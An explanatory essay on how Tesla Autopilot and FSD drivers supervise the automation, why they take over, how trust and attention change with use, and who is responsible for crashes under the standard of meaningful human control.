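A more reliable system can still be safer overall, but how much safer depends on the driver. Suppose one system makes a dangerous error every 10 km, and its tense driver misses one error in 10,000. Another makes one every 10,000 km, but its relaxed driver misses one in ten. Both then have one uncorrected error per 100,000 km, although the second system errs a thousand times less often.

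The interviews cannot show that reliability alone caused the difference in readiness. Drivers used Autopilot mainly on highways and FSD Beta mainly in cities, where there is more to watch. They had also used Autopilot for more than three times as long as FSD Beta. Tesla had chosen the FSD Beta testers partly by their safety scores and had told them by email to be ready to act immediately. The cabin camera enforced this instruction to some extent, and one participant complained that it had already given him two strikes out of five.

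### Whether the contrast still holds

Since those interviews, Tesla has replaced FSD Beta with FSD (Supervised). In August 2026, TechSpot described an Uber driver who estimated that he relies on it about 95% of the time, so he cannot be taking over every 400 metres. His estimate suggests that the software needs far fewer corrections than FSD Beta did, but it is not evidence of how closely he watches.

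If frequent errors kept the testers alert, smoother software should make drivers relax, as Autopilot did. The 2022 interviews hint at this. Two of the drivers who described nodding off or losing track of a highway trip called the system "FSD" or "Full Self-Driving", though Nordhoff and colleagues filed their accounts under Autopilot. The product's name evidently did not keep these drivers alert on a long, easy road.

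Drivers may also relax only in places they know. One participant in *Disuse of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS)* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2025) usually left Full Self-Driving on along familiar routes but would switch it off partway to a new destination. Another participant still called the software a beta, so some of these interviews probably describe the older version.

Tesla now uses the cabin camera to check attention, so owners of FSD (Supervised) may face forward more than Autopilot users did in 2022 but be no more likely to expect a failure. This would matter most in city driving, where the testers' main protection was that they were tense.

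### Why drivers and cars switch the automation off

In the published version of the disengagement study, Nordhoff sorts the reasons for switching off into five categories and 35 narrower causes. Each total below is the sum of the paper's counts for the causes in that category.

| Category | Causes | Hits | Most frequent causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver's view of how the car drives | 17 | 516 | Turns (186), failure that the driver expects (138) |
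| Surroundings that the car cannot handle | 7 | 495 | Objects and events (149), merging or splitting lanes (87), heavy traffic (80), weather (75) |
| The driver's own state or plans | 5 | 57 | Frustration (17), enjoyment of driving (17), a short or hurried trip (14) |
| Other people | 3 | 54 | Uncomfortable passengers (28), reckless drivers (14) |
| The car's checks on the driver | 3 | 37 | Inattention (19), wrong force on the wheel (10), speeding (8) |

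As in the trust analysis, a hit is a pair of related words close together in the transcripts, so the figures don't count drivers or takeovers. The method is crude. Embarrassment has only two hits, although a cause had to come up in at least five interviews to be included. The figure for turns may be too high because people also talk about "turning" a system off.

The automation can switch off when it cannot detect the lane markings, when water or snow covers the car's cameras, or when it detects that the driver is not paying attention. Drivers could usually work out why it had switched off, but one participant, alone on a freeway at night, saw a red steering wheel on the screen and an order to take over immediately, and never learned the reason. Drivers who exceeded the system's speed limit, for example while passing a lorry, could also lose the automation until they had stopped and parked.

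### Harm, discomfort, haste and courtesy

Nordhoff's categories group takeovers by what prompted them, so a single category such as "intersections" includes both takeovers that may have prevented a crash and those that made the trip quicker or less awkward. Readers can tell many of these apart using the examples in the two versions of the study.

Some drivers took over to prevent harm. When FSD Beta began an unnecessary lane change, one driver looked back, saw a motorcycle approaching fast and took control. Another stopped at a rural railway crossing without gates or lights, then switched on FSD Beta. The screen showed the passing train as a row of lorries. Then the lorries vanished from the screen, and the car accelerated towards the train until the driver braked.

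Drivers also took over because they felt uncomfortable. One participant thought the car would probably get round a corner safely but took over because it didn't drive the way he did. Another found that the car braked later than he would when traffic ahead slowed. He was fairly sure it would stop, but braked himself about 80% of the time.

Drivers also commonly took over because they were in a hurry, and in these cases the automation often drove more cautiously than they did. They took over when they were late, when they had 15 minutes to fetch a sandwich, or when they wanted to close the gap to the car in front because everyone else in the queue had done so.

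Some owners took over because of how the car's driving might look to other people. One participant said that most of his takeovers were for the benefit of other drivers, who might think his car was about to pull out in front of them. Another switched the system off because a woman walking her dog might see the car make a terrible turn. Passengers could also discourage use of the system. One man's wife told him to get the divorce papers if he used FSD Beta with her in the car again.

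Courtesy and safety can overlap, because an impatient driver behind may do something dangerous. But they can also conflict. At roundabouts, one participant pressed the accelerator because he felt anxious about holding up the vehicle behind him. This overrides the car's cautious driving, so he has to judge the gap correctly himself.

Even the driver often cannot tell whether a takeover prevented a crash. After one driver took over in a turn, a passenger judged that the car would have got through safely, though it had looked scary. A count of takeovers therefore overstates how often the car was about to crash, and it leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

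### Drivers who choose not to use it

Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed 35 American drivers of Level 2 cars about when they avoided the automation or switched it off. A recruitment agency found the participants, 18 women and 17 men aged 24 to 62, who each had more than six months' experience using automated speed and steering control together. The sample was much less male than the one in the Delft interviews and did not depend on Tesla forums. The researchers identified themes but did not count them, so the study does not show how common each reason is. They also did not compare makes of car.

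| Area | Theme | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Driving task | Strategic: choosing the route | The car takes the quickest way when the driver would rather pass the woods |
| Driving task | Tactical: dealing with traffic | The driver has to brake for every stop sign and then switch cruise control on again |
| Driving task | Operational: handling the car | The car takes a curved exit too fast, or waits too long at a four-way stop |
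| Human | Sense of control | The driver enjoys driving or dislikes giving it up |
| Human | Knowledge | The driver does not know how far the car can see on a hilly road |
| Human | Trust | The driver doubts that the car would react to a child running into the street |
| Human | Responsibility | The driver would answer for a crash, both in law and in conscience |
| Environment | Road users | Cyclists, pedestrians and road workers move unpredictably |
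| Environment | Road situation | Traffic cones contradict the painted lane markings |

Several participants had good reasons to avoid the system. One driver's car had started to drive into a construction area, past a cone at the roadside. Another driver's car kept steering back toward the painted lane when cones directed traffic elsewhere. Others had never seen a failure but did not want to risk one in a school zone.

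### When an early takeover is good supervision

Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios treat most of this behaviour as a problem for designers to reduce. They argue that driver assistance generally detects and responds to hazards better than people do, so drivers who switch it off lose a safety benefit. They use "disuse" for both a lasting refusal to use the automation and switching it off in a particular situation.

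Disuse, in the older definition that Nordhoff and De Winter follow, means leaving automation off when it would help. A driver who takes over from a cruise control that cannot detect stop signs, on a street with many of them, is instead doing what a Level 2 system requires. The driver also usually keeps some assistance, because automatic emergency braking normally stays active during manual driving.

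Taking over early also saves the time a driver would spend finding out whether the car will respond. Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h towards a stationary queue. Its driver would normally start braking gently about 99 metres away, at 2.5 metres per second squared, and would stop comfortably whatever the automation did. The automation usually brakes later and harder, starting at 62 metres and slowing at 4 metres per second squared. If the driver waits until then and the car does not brake, he needs perhaps 1 second to recognise the failure and 0.5 seconds to reach the brake. That leaves only 28 metres, and even if he brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, he hits the queue at about 35 km/h.

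A driver will sometimes take over when the car would have managed. One who never did so would almost certainly be taking over too late. Taking over unnecessarily means a few seconds of ordinary driving, while failing to take over when needed may kill someone.

Early takeovers have drawbacks. A driver who always brakes first never learns whether the car would have stopped, so his trust may stay too low. Grabbing the wheel abruptly can itself be dangerous, and a driver who takes over because he is in a hurry may drive worse than the automation. Nordhoff and De Winter accept that switching off the automation may be necessary to avoid a crash, and Nordhoff adds that nobody has established whether disengagements raise or lower crash risk overall. The effect probably depends on why the driver takes over.

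Staying hands-off too long seems to be the greater danger for drowsy or bored drivers. In the 2020–21 questionnaire, Nordhoff and colleagues found that drivers commonly switched the automation off when driving was fun, but rarely when they noticed themselves getting bored or sleepy.

### What "always ready" can mean

The Delft interviewer asked, "Do you typically stay prepared to take corrective actions at all times?" Because the question includes both "typically" and "at all times", a driver who is ready on most trips and one who is always ready could both say yes. Tesla had also told participants to stay prepared, so they knew which answer was correct.

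When a driver says he is ready to take over, his answer establishes that he knows the rule and intends to follow it. If he also describes a raised foot and a firm grip, we learn something about his habits and the kind of error he expects. Admissions of inattention are stronger evidence, since few people would invent a story about working on a laptop at the wheel. But a driver cannot observe his own reaction time, and if the car has never failed without warning while he was driving, he is predicting what he would do.

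Drivers may also sincerely believe they were ready to take over when they could not have been. One participant admitted nodding off on long, straight, empty highways but said he would never do so with other cars around. He explained that if he saw any cars, he was paying attention.

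## Who drivers hold responsible, and whether they are in meaningful control

Owners who admit they are not always ready to take over seldom blame the car. One driver in the Delft interviews said if he wrecked his car, it would be his fault and not Tesla's. Another expected to lose in court if he blamed Autopilot for a crash. Tesla also holds drivers responsible, requiring them to agree before using Autopilot to keep their hands on the wheel and to remain in control of the car and responsible for it at all times, as Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) note in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*.

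These drivers know that others will blame them for a crash, even one they may not have been able to prevent. Most people think it unfair to blame someone for an outcome they couldn't control. Researchers at Delft therefore ask whether partially automated cars are under meaningful human control. This standard requires that a system respond to human reasons and that people can trace its actions to someone able to bear responsibility for them.

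### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in a 2004 paper about machines that learn. Engineers do not specify what such a machine will do in every situation, so neither they nor its users can fully predict its behaviour. It seems unfair to blame them for an action they could neither foresee nor prevent, but the machine cannot be held responsible either.

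Suppose a Level 2 car suddenly steers towards a cyclist, and the driver, who is watching the road, has less than a second to react. The engineers trained the software on a vast number of examples and never wrote a rule that would produce this manoeuvre. The managers who released the software expected some errors, but not this one. They all contributed to the harm, but none of them could both foresee and stop it.

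Meaningful human control began as a demand in the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful human control over autonomous systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned it into two conditions, tracking and tracing. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, extending it from individuals to systems of people and machines. In that theory, a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022), by Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, describes how a Delft project of engineers, philosophers and psychologists then developed the account for cars.

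### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if it behaves as the relevant people have reason to expect. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) distinguish between moral reasons (such as respecting the rules of the road), strategic reasons (getting home), tactical reasons (overtaking) and operational reasons (steering). If a driver wants to change lanes smoothly and the car swings across sharply, it fails to track the driver's reasons even though it reaches the lane the driver wanted.

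Other people's reasons count too. A pedestrian has reason to expect a car to stop at a crossing. If the car drives on because its owner is in a hurry, it tracks the owner's reasons but not the pedestrian's. The tracking condition does not specify which reasons come first, so someone must decide.

Tracking also does not depend on who is holding the wheel. In principle, people can have meaningful control over a driverless taxi if it reliably behaves as they have reason to expect, and a driver with both hands on the wheel can lack it if the car does something he doesn't want and can't stop.

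A system meets the tracing condition if at least one person involved in its design or use understands it, can act on it and accepts moral responsibility for what it does. In practice, different people often meet different requirements. Suppose a carmaker's engineers know that the lane centring tends to follow old markings through roadworks, but the driver does not. He has accepted responsibility on the touchscreen, and only he can turn the wheel when the car heads for the cones. Nobody meets all three requirements, so the system fails the tracing condition. If the carmaker had explained the problem clearly and the driver had time to react, a crash would be traceable to him.

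In *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* (2023), Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties that designers can work towards.

| Property | What it could mean for a Level 2 car |
|---|---|
| The designers state in which morally significant situations the system may operate | The maker decides whether the car may drive itself past a school at closing time, and the software enforces the decision |
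| People and the system have compatible representations of each other and the situation | The driver can tell whether the car has detected a cyclist, and the car can tell whether the driver is watching |
| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | The driver answers for errors that he had the time and means to correct |
| Explicit links connect the system's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility | Investigators can establish whose decision, at the wheel or during development, led to the car's action |

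Drivers' responsibility, ability and authority are hardest to match in Level 2 cars. Drivers have full authority because they may override the car at any time, but their ability varies with how many seconds they have, how well they understand the system and how closely they are watching.

### Applying the standard to the Tesla interviews

Suryana and colleagues applied both conditions to the 2022 interviews with Tesla drivers. To avoid translation errors, they excluded four interviews conducted in German, which left 99 of the 103.

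For tracking, the researchers considered the safety expectations of the driver and the manufacturer. They selected four features: automatic emergency braking, collision warning, blind-spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance, which steers to help keep the car in its lane. The interviewer had not asked about these features specifically, so a program searched the transcripts for them. To find mentions of emergency braking, for example, it looked for a word such as "emergency" or "urgent" within 20 words of one such as "braking" or "deceleration". The researchers chose the initial search words and used a language model to suggest related ones.

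They then judged each passage in two ways. If the driver's description of the feature matched the one on Tesla's website, they coded the feature as working as specified and counted the manufacturer's expectations as met. If the driver spoke of feeling safe, relaxed or able to rely on the feature, they counted the driver's expectations as met.

| Feature | Met both parties' expectations | Met only the manufacturer's | Met neither party's |
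|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Braked for a vehicle that had stopped suddenly | Prevented collisions, but hesitated afterwards | Would have run over a piece of wood on the road |
| Collision warning | Alerted the driver to a car veering in from the next lane | Warned about a turning car some 200 metres away | Sounded an alarm every time the display restarted |
| Blind-spot monitoring | Helped a driver with no sight on his right side to change lanes | – | Missed vehicles because sunlight blinded a camera |
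| Lane departure avoidance | Kept its lane on a 7,500-mile (12,000 km) trip | Passed too close to parked vehicles | Stayed in a turning lane and drove straight on |

In more than 80% of the mentions of lane departure avoidance and blind-spot monitoring, the feature worked as specified and the driver felt safe. Drivers reported similar numbers of good and bad experiences with emergency braking and collision warning. When a feature did not work as specified, no driver felt positive about it.

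The cases that met only the manufacturer's expectations are the most useful to designers, because the car was doing what its maker intended. To help the driver who felt unsafe beside parked vehicles, designers would have to change how much room the car leaves, since there was no fault to fix.

### How well this measures tracking

Three of the four features, emergency braking, collision warning and blind-spot monitoring, also work when a person is driving, so they are not partial automation. Lane departure avoidance can too, but in many of the quotations under that heading, drivers praise Autopilot's continuous steering on highways. The result of over 80% therefore combines a back-up for manual drivers with one of the automation's easiest jobs. We can learn little from it about how the car chooses a gap at a junction, where drivers felt much less safe.

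The test of whether a feature worked as specified is also lenient towards the manufacturer. Suryana and colleagues adapted it from an international standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which covers systems that are dangerous even when nothing has broken, because their designers did not prepare them for certain situations. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Dutch research organisation TNO, distinguishes what a system must do to be safe, what its designers specified and what it actually does. The interview study compares only what the designers specified with what drivers recall the system doing, so a car that follows an inadequate specification passes.

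The specifications were also newer than the cars' software. Drivers described the software they were using in the first half of 2022, but the researchers list Tesla web pages they consulted in 2024. The researchers could have misclassified a feature that Tesla had improved or redescribed in between.

Some coding decisions could have gone either way. The researchers code the car driving straight on from a turning lane as a failure, although they write that the feature was working as intended because it kept the car in its lane. Nobody checked whether a second person would have made the same choices. Some of the themes also rest on very few people. Two drivers praised the automation for long trips, and two praised it for complicated highways.

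The biggest difficulty is using a driver's feelings to represent his expectations. This can be checked against the team's earlier paper from the same interviews, which recorded separately whether the car did what the driver expected and whether he felt safe. The table shows the number of passages for each driving task.

| Driving task | Felt safe, car did as expected | Felt safe, car did not | Felt unsafe, car did as expected | Felt unsafe, car did not |
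|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Braking | 19 | 7 | 0 | 21 |
| Changing lanes | 9 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Keeping in lane | 11 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 41 | 13 | 0 | 37 |

Drivers who felt unsafe always described a car that had not done what they expected, but so did drivers in 13 of the 54 passages (24%) about feeling safe. One driver felt safe because he kept his foot on the accelerator and could cancel sudden braking. Another, who had never felt unsafe, braked himself when the car slowed too late for a stop sign. If researchers treated feeling safe as proof that the car had met expectations, they would count both cases as successes for the car, even though the drivers were describing how they made up for its errors.

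Trust followed the car's behaviour more closely. In 22 of the 24 passages expressing trust, the car had behaved as expected, and in nine of the ten expressing distrust, it had not. These numbers are so small that coding a few passages differently would change this pattern.

### What drivers said about their own part

To assess tracing, Suryana and colleagues checked drivers against three requirements taken from Tesla's instructions. Drivers had to be able to correct the car, be aware of their responsibility, and know that they should stay alert and keep both hands on the wheel. The researchers grouped the answers into themes and kept those that at least five drivers mentioned.

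| Requirement | Theme | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: hands on the wheel | Both hands | 39 |
| | One hand | 13 |
| | Depends on whether Autopilot or FSD Beta is on | 16 |
| Knowledge: staying alert | Watching the surroundings | 17 |
| | Less alert on highways | 7 |
| | Depends on the system | 26 |
| Capability: correcting the car | Readiness at the steering wheel | 19 |
| | Readiness at the pedals | 10 |
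| | Depends on the system | 28 |
| Awareness of responsibility | Agrees to keep control and responsibility | 19 |

This table doesn't establish that three times as many drivers used both hands as used one. Suryana and colleagues concentrated on whether drivers kept their hands on the wheel "at all times", and one driver they quote under "both hands" had simply replied, "I do", which could mean one hand or two. Nordhoff and colleagues, who used the answers about hand positions, had counted far more one-handed drivers in the same interviews.

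The answers also reflect drivers' obedience more than their knowledge. A driver who steers with one hand may know the rule, and one participant admitted keeping both hands on the wheel only to avoid a penalty. A driver can also know the rule without knowing what the system cannot do.

The 19 drivers who affirmed their responsibility are about a fifth of the sample, but the rest did not necessarily reject it. Some drivers readily accept responsibility, but we can't tell from this figure how many do. The question about responsibility does not appear in the published list, and the researchers inferred it from recordings in which drivers read it aloud before answering. They also dropped any theme with fewer than five drivers, so four drivers could have blamed Tesla without appearing in the table.

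Suryana and colleagues conclude that Autopilot and FSD Beta do not fully satisfy the conditions of meaningful human control. They chose the driver as the responsible person in advance, because Tesla assigns drivers that role, and did not examine whether someone else would fit it better. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one suitable person in the system's design or use, so an engineer or manager might still qualify if the driver does not.

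A driver who ignores the rules may also be easier to hold responsible than one who follows them. The Autopilot user who worked on a laptop had been told to watch the road and could have done so, but chose not to. If he had crashed, most people could easily have traced at least part of the blame to him. His conduct was dangerous, but it leaves a smaller responsibility gap than an attentive driver's failure to catch a sudden error.

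The conclusion that the systems "do not fully satisfy" the standard is also hard to interpret without a threshold, because every system will sometimes disappoint someone. In a list of propositions for debate that accompanies his doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) predicts that nobody will ever hear a system described as fully under meaningful human control. He treats meaningful human control as a principle to guide design. The interviews are more useful for that purpose because they identify where a car's behaviour differs from what its driver expects.

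### Accepting blame and being able to prevent harm

A driver who says that a crash would be his fault is accepting that he should answer for it afterwards, but this gives him no more control over the car. Whether he could have prevented the crash depends on what the car did, how much warning its movement gave and what he was doing at the time.

Suppose a driver needs 1.5 seconds to recognise and correct a steering error. One day the car drifts towards the oncoming lane over four seconds, and he steers it back. Another day it swerves and hits an oncoming vehicle one second later. He is equally attentive and accepts the same responsibility on both days, but he has enough time to correct the error only on the first.

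Even an error that the driver notices can be hard to correct. Suryana and colleagues cite a simulator study by Paula and colleagues (2023) in which 78% of drivers were unable to override phantom braking. Drivers are allowed to override the car at any time, but researchers have to measure whether they are able to do so separately for each kind of error.

Accepting responsibility can still improve a driver's ability indirectly. One participant said he was vigilant because he was responsible for the car's mistakes and so had to pay close attention. But he also felt fairly secure that the car was doing a good job. A sense of responsibility may make a driver want to watch but not be strong enough to keep him watching for two hours when nothing happens.

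Interviews cannot establish how capable drivers are, and driving recordings do not show what drivers understood and accepted. In his thesis, Suryana reports that simulator driving data capture some aspects of tracking, but researchers cannot infer tracing from behaviour alone. If a driver doesn't touch the wheel before a collision, the recording looks the same whether he trusted the car to stop, did not see the danger or believed he was not in charge.

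### When drivers are wrong about who is driving

A driver can accept responsibility for supervising the car's steering without realising that the car has stopped steering. This mode confusion means that he lacks the understanding that tracing requires. He also fails to meet the requirement for compatible representations in Cavalcante Siebert's list.

Van der Ploeg and colleagues identify three causes. A driver may misread what the car is doing, for example by assuming it has slowed for traffic when it has slowed on a hill. He may have wrong beliefs about what a system can do, such as thinking emergency braking detects animals when it detects only vehicles. Or he may know how the system works but not grasp the danger, and look away because he does not realise it cannot handle a complicated merge. These causes can reinforce one another, since a driver with wrong beliefs about the system is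 more likely to misread its signals.

Their report summarises three road studies of the Tesla Model S. In 2017, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley published a diary of her first six months with the car. Her most frequent problem was mode confusion. The lever for cruise control and automated steering sat directly below the turn-signal lever, and several times the car sped up when she meant to signal a lane change. A designer could remove this cause of confusion, though one expert's diary is not enough to estimate how often other owners make the same mistake.

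Banks and colleagues (2018) observed drivers who often thought the car was in one mode when it was in another, even though they were alert and keen to stay in control. A driver who makes this mistake has not necessarily been careless, which matters when deciding whether it is fair to hold them responsible.

Wilson and colleagues (2020) recorded several drivers who believed the car was steering when only cruise control was on, or when they were driving entirely by hand. The drivers often discovered the error when a researcher pointed it out or the car behaved unexpectedly, rather than by looking at the display. One man saw that the blue Autopilot symbol was missing only after he noticed that he had to steer along the lane himself. Most respondents to the 2020–21 questionnaire said they always knew when partial automation was on, and Wilson's drivers might well have said the same before someone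 corrected them.

None of the confusion in these three studies led to a hazardous situation, according to van der Ploeg and colleagues. The studies are several years old and concern one Tesla model, whose controls and display have since changed. They show that attentive drivers can lose track of the mode, but not how often this happens in current cars.

Mode confusion becomes dangerous when it combines with other factors, as in a hypothetical case from the TNO report. A driver on a motorway means to switch on a hands-off system but presses the button next to the right one. The display does not show him that the automation is still off, so he lets go of the wheel, and the car drifts into the next lane and hits another vehicle. The driver made a mistake, but the manufacturer put the buttons side by side and gave him no way to notice. Blaming only the driver would leave the display unchanged,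 and the next driver to press the wrong button might not notice either.

Taking over can create confusion because cars differ in which functions stay on afterwards. For example, a driver may be used to lane centring that resumes after he steers around a pothole. In a car where it switches off instead, he may steer around the pothole correctly but then let the car drift out of its lane because he expects lane centring to resume.

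Researchers also have trouble identifying mode confusion, because a slow takeover may instead result from tiredness, distraction or a heavy workload. Asking drivers which mode is on can remind them to check, and asking them afterwards relies on their memory. Van der Ploeg and colleagues therefore recommend combining methods, such as testing drivers' knowledge and recording where they look.

### Is it fair to make the driver responsible?

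One argument for holding drivers responsible is that they know the car needs supervision, accept the terms before using it, and choose to switch on the automation. They also decide where, when and in what weather to use it, can override it, and benefit from easier driving. A clear rule that drivers are responsible is also practical, because somebody has to watch the road and the person in the driver's seat is the only one there to do it. Drivers might watch less carefully if they expected the manufacturer to take the blame.

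A white paper from Delft University of Technology describes this arrangement as one-sided. According to the paper, a duty to intervene immediately may be acceptable for now, but it is questionable whether someone who has become a passenger can reasonably be expected to take the wheel at any moment. Suryana and colleagues cite a similar objection by Hansson and colleagues (2021), who see a serious ethical problem in systems that encourage people to rely on them but still require constant supervision. On this view, the manufacturer gives the driver a task that people do poorly, makes it harder by building a car that rarely errs, and holds the driver responsible for the result.

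The driver's agreement to supervise the car gives only limited support for holding him responsible for a crash. He agrees before he knows which errors the car will make or how his attention will change after months of uneventful driving. He may also be unable to do what he agreed to do. If the car swerves and leaves him one second to react when he needs one and a half, he cannot avoid the crash.

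A better reply from defenders of the rule is that a driver who cannot stay attentive can switch the automation off. We blame people who fall asleep at the wheel of an ordinary car because they could have stopped when they felt tired, even though they could not steer while asleep. The same reasoning applies to the participants who relied on Autopilot when exhausted, and to the one who used it after drinking too much.

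It works less well for ordinary complacency. To switch the automation off in time, drivers have to notice that their attention has slipped, and inattention makes that harder to notice. The dispute therefore depends partly on how often drivers who are trying to supervise can tell that they have stopped doing it well. The more often they can, the fairer it is to blame them for carrying on.

Assigning responsibility the same way in every crash would be unfair. A driver who types an email for 20 seconds could watch the road but chooses not to, so he deserves much of the blame. An attentive driver deserves no blame for failing to correct an error that nobody could have corrected in time. Between these two cases is the driver who looks at the road but reacts a second too late because he expects the car to brake, as it has many times before. His lapse is a predictable effect of normal use, and the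 manufacturer can better predict how common such lapses will be than he can.

According to van der Ploeg and colleagues, a SOTIF analysis has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver not paying attention when the system requires it. A manufacturer that follows the SOTIF standard therefore cannot assume that drivers will always supervise the system perfectly. The standard does not cover deliberate abuse in the same way, because engineers cannot predict it reliably. But the line between foreseeable misuse and deliberate abuse is not always clear, particularly if many owners behave in the same way and the manufacturer knows it.

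Holding the manufacturer responsible for a predictable lapse does not mean excusing the driver. Both can bear serious responsibility for the same harm, as when a garage fits faulty brakes and the owner drives too fast. In *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023) argue that drivers, occupants, vehicle designers and governments all have a part in keeping automated vehicles under control. Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues had already suggested, after reviewing documented accidents, that there is a gap in who controls such cars. In *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025) treat this as a pressing problem for regulators. These papers come from overlapping groups at Delft, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

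Requiring the driver to supervise is a defensible way to divide the work while the car still needs a driver. It is much less convincing as a full account of who should be held responsible for a crash, because it leaves out whether the driver could have prevented it.

Suryana makes a more pessimistic claim in his thesis propositions, that the only way to keep a person feeling responsible during automated driving is to make sure they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. The interviews give this some support, since drivers were most vigilant with FSD Beta, which frightened them, and least vigilant with Autopilot, which did not. The claim is too strong, because some Autopilot users said they watched carefully out of a sense of duty. But if he is even partly right, each improvement that makes the car feel safer will also weaken one of drivers' reasons for watching it.

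## How trust and attention change with use

Owners who have used partial automation for years often remember their trust in it growing, and some remember paying less attention as it grew. Researchers cannot check these memories through interviews alone, so they have also lent people cars fitted with cameras and compared how the drivers behaved in the first days and a few weeks later.

### What long-term users remember

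Between March and July 2024, Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed 17 users of Tesla's FSD over Zoom, for 45 to 60 minutes each. They found six on Reddit, Facebook and X, and most of the rest through direct messages and referrals. All had used FSD for at least six months, and 15 of the 17 used it for 90% or more of their driving. The sample did not include people who had tried FSD and given it up.

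By then Tesla had replaced FSD Beta with FSD (Supervised), but 15 participants had been users for two years or longer, so their memories cover several generations of software. One participant reported five years of use but was probably counting older features as well, because Tesla had been testing city-street driving with customers for less than four years.

Several participants traced their confidence to what the researchers call "saves", moments when the car seemed to detect a danger before they did. One participant's car swerved away from a vehicle that had run a red light. Another's detected a passing cyclist the driver had missed, and a third participant said the car often slowed for pedestrians before the driver had seen them.

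After a save, the driver knows that the system detected one hazard, but not how many others it misses. A driver who keeps noticing pedestrians after the car does may also be watching less closely than if he were driving himself. The participant whose car avoided the red-light runner also praised it for driving perfectly through a storm so heavy that the road was barely visible through the windscreen. In those conditions the driver could not supervise the car and would probably not have caught an error.

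Many participants found driving less tiring with FSD. One estimated that they had driven about one mile of a 600-mile trip by hand. Another had fallen asleep for a few seconds on the highway. A third participant's attention varied. They said they zoned out so completely on long drives that they could forget they were driving, but were more alert after the car made an unexpected manoeuvre.

Such surprises kept some participants cautious. One had been through certain junctions about a hundred times and said the car drove them the same way 98 times, then did something different without warning. A military officer who had monitored aircraft systems always watched for mistakes, even when the car was driving well.

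Some participants had lost confidence in their own driving. One felt nervous when switching back to manual control, and another sometimes turned FSD off to stay in practice. In the Delft interviews, 19 of the 103 Tesla drivers had described losing skill or ease in manual driving. Neither team tested how well anyone drove, and nervous drivers may still drive well. But an owner who covers 15,000 km a year and uses the system for 90% of it drives only 1,500 km by hand, and will get even less practice if nervousness leads him to use the automation more.

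Mukherjee and colleagues see a trade-off, because participants who felt less sure of their manual driving had often become better at supervising the car. One participant usually knew what the car was about to do, and another found takeovers less frightening after managing a few.

Participants had learned how to supervise the system mostly from other owners. Ten of the 17 named YouTube as a source, and one learned by watching her husband. This informal teaching was useful because several had heard about phantom braking or difficult junctions before they encountered them. However, a video can show an error without showing how often it happens, and an experienced owner's advice may describe software that the car no longer runs.

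### What a clean record can teach

In the earlier hypothetical example, where the car missed one obstacle every 20,000 km on average, nearly half of drivers saw no misses in a year. A new owner has even less experience by which to judge the car. If serious errors happen at that rate, the chance of seeing none in the first 2,000 km is e^(−2,000/20,000) = e^(−0.1), or about 90%.

Of 1,000 such owners, about 905 would have seen no serious errors, and the other 95 would have seen them at ten times the true rate or more. If many of those 95 stopped using the system, a researcher who later interviewed regular users would mostly meet people who had never seen a serious error.

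Even an owner who reasoned perfectly could learn little from driving 2,000 km without a serious system error. Suppose he initially thought it equally likely that his car averaged one such error every 20,000 km or every 200,000 km. The safer system would cover 2,000 km without one about 99% of the time, and the more dangerous system about 90% of the time, so he should raise his estimate that he has the safer system from 50% to only 52%. He would need about 60,000 km without a serious error to rule out the higher error rate with 95% confidence, which would take four years at 15,000 km a year. If the manufacturer updated the software every two months, that evidence would span about two dozen versions.

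Trust can rise much faster than this. For *Acceptance and Trust* (2023), Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues took 30 people onto a German motorway in a Mercedes EQS with Drive Pilot. This is a Level 3 system, so drivers may look away from the road until it signals them to take over. At the time, it worked only at speeds up to 60 km/h and behind another vehicle. None of the participants had used a Level 3 system before.

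Participants filled in the same questionnaire before and after the drive. Their average trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12 on a seven-point scale, and their mistrust fell from 2.55 to 2.03. But the system was on for only about 16 minutes per person, in which the car could travel at most 16 km. If the system made one serious error per 20,000 km, a participant would have a 99.9% chance of seeing none in that distance.

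Some of the rise in trust was reasonable, because the drivers had learned how to operate the system and how it normally behaved. But they had learned almost nothing about its rare errors. Their rating of how safe they felt rose from 4.43 to 4.70, which was not statistically significant. Nine of them still felt they had to monitor the car.

The drive also affected how participants behaved with partial automation. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues saw participants who had just used the Level 3 system drive with their hands off the wheel when only the Level 2 system was on, until it warned them to take hold again. The researchers could not tell whether these drivers trusted the Level 2 system too much or were confused about which system was active.

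### Learning, relaxing and new software

Owners tend to describe three separate changes over time as getting used to the car, though each affects their readiness to take over differently.

| Change | What it might look like | Effect on readiness |
|---|---|---|
| The driver learns | Fewer checks of the display, and early takeovers where the car usually errs | Better, at least for errors that recur |
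| The driver relaxes | More phone use and more time with hands off the wheel, mainly with the automation on | Worse |
| The software changes | Many drivers behave differently after the same update | Better or worse |

One of Mukherjee's participants said that phantom braking had become less frequent in recent versions of the software. The software may have improved, but drivers may also experience less phantom braking because they have learned where it happens and switch the system off before they get there.

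Another participant had to learn to trust the car again after each update by working out what it could and could not do. A cautious driver may do this every time, but someone who is busy may skip it and assume that the update fixed some faults and kept what already worked well.

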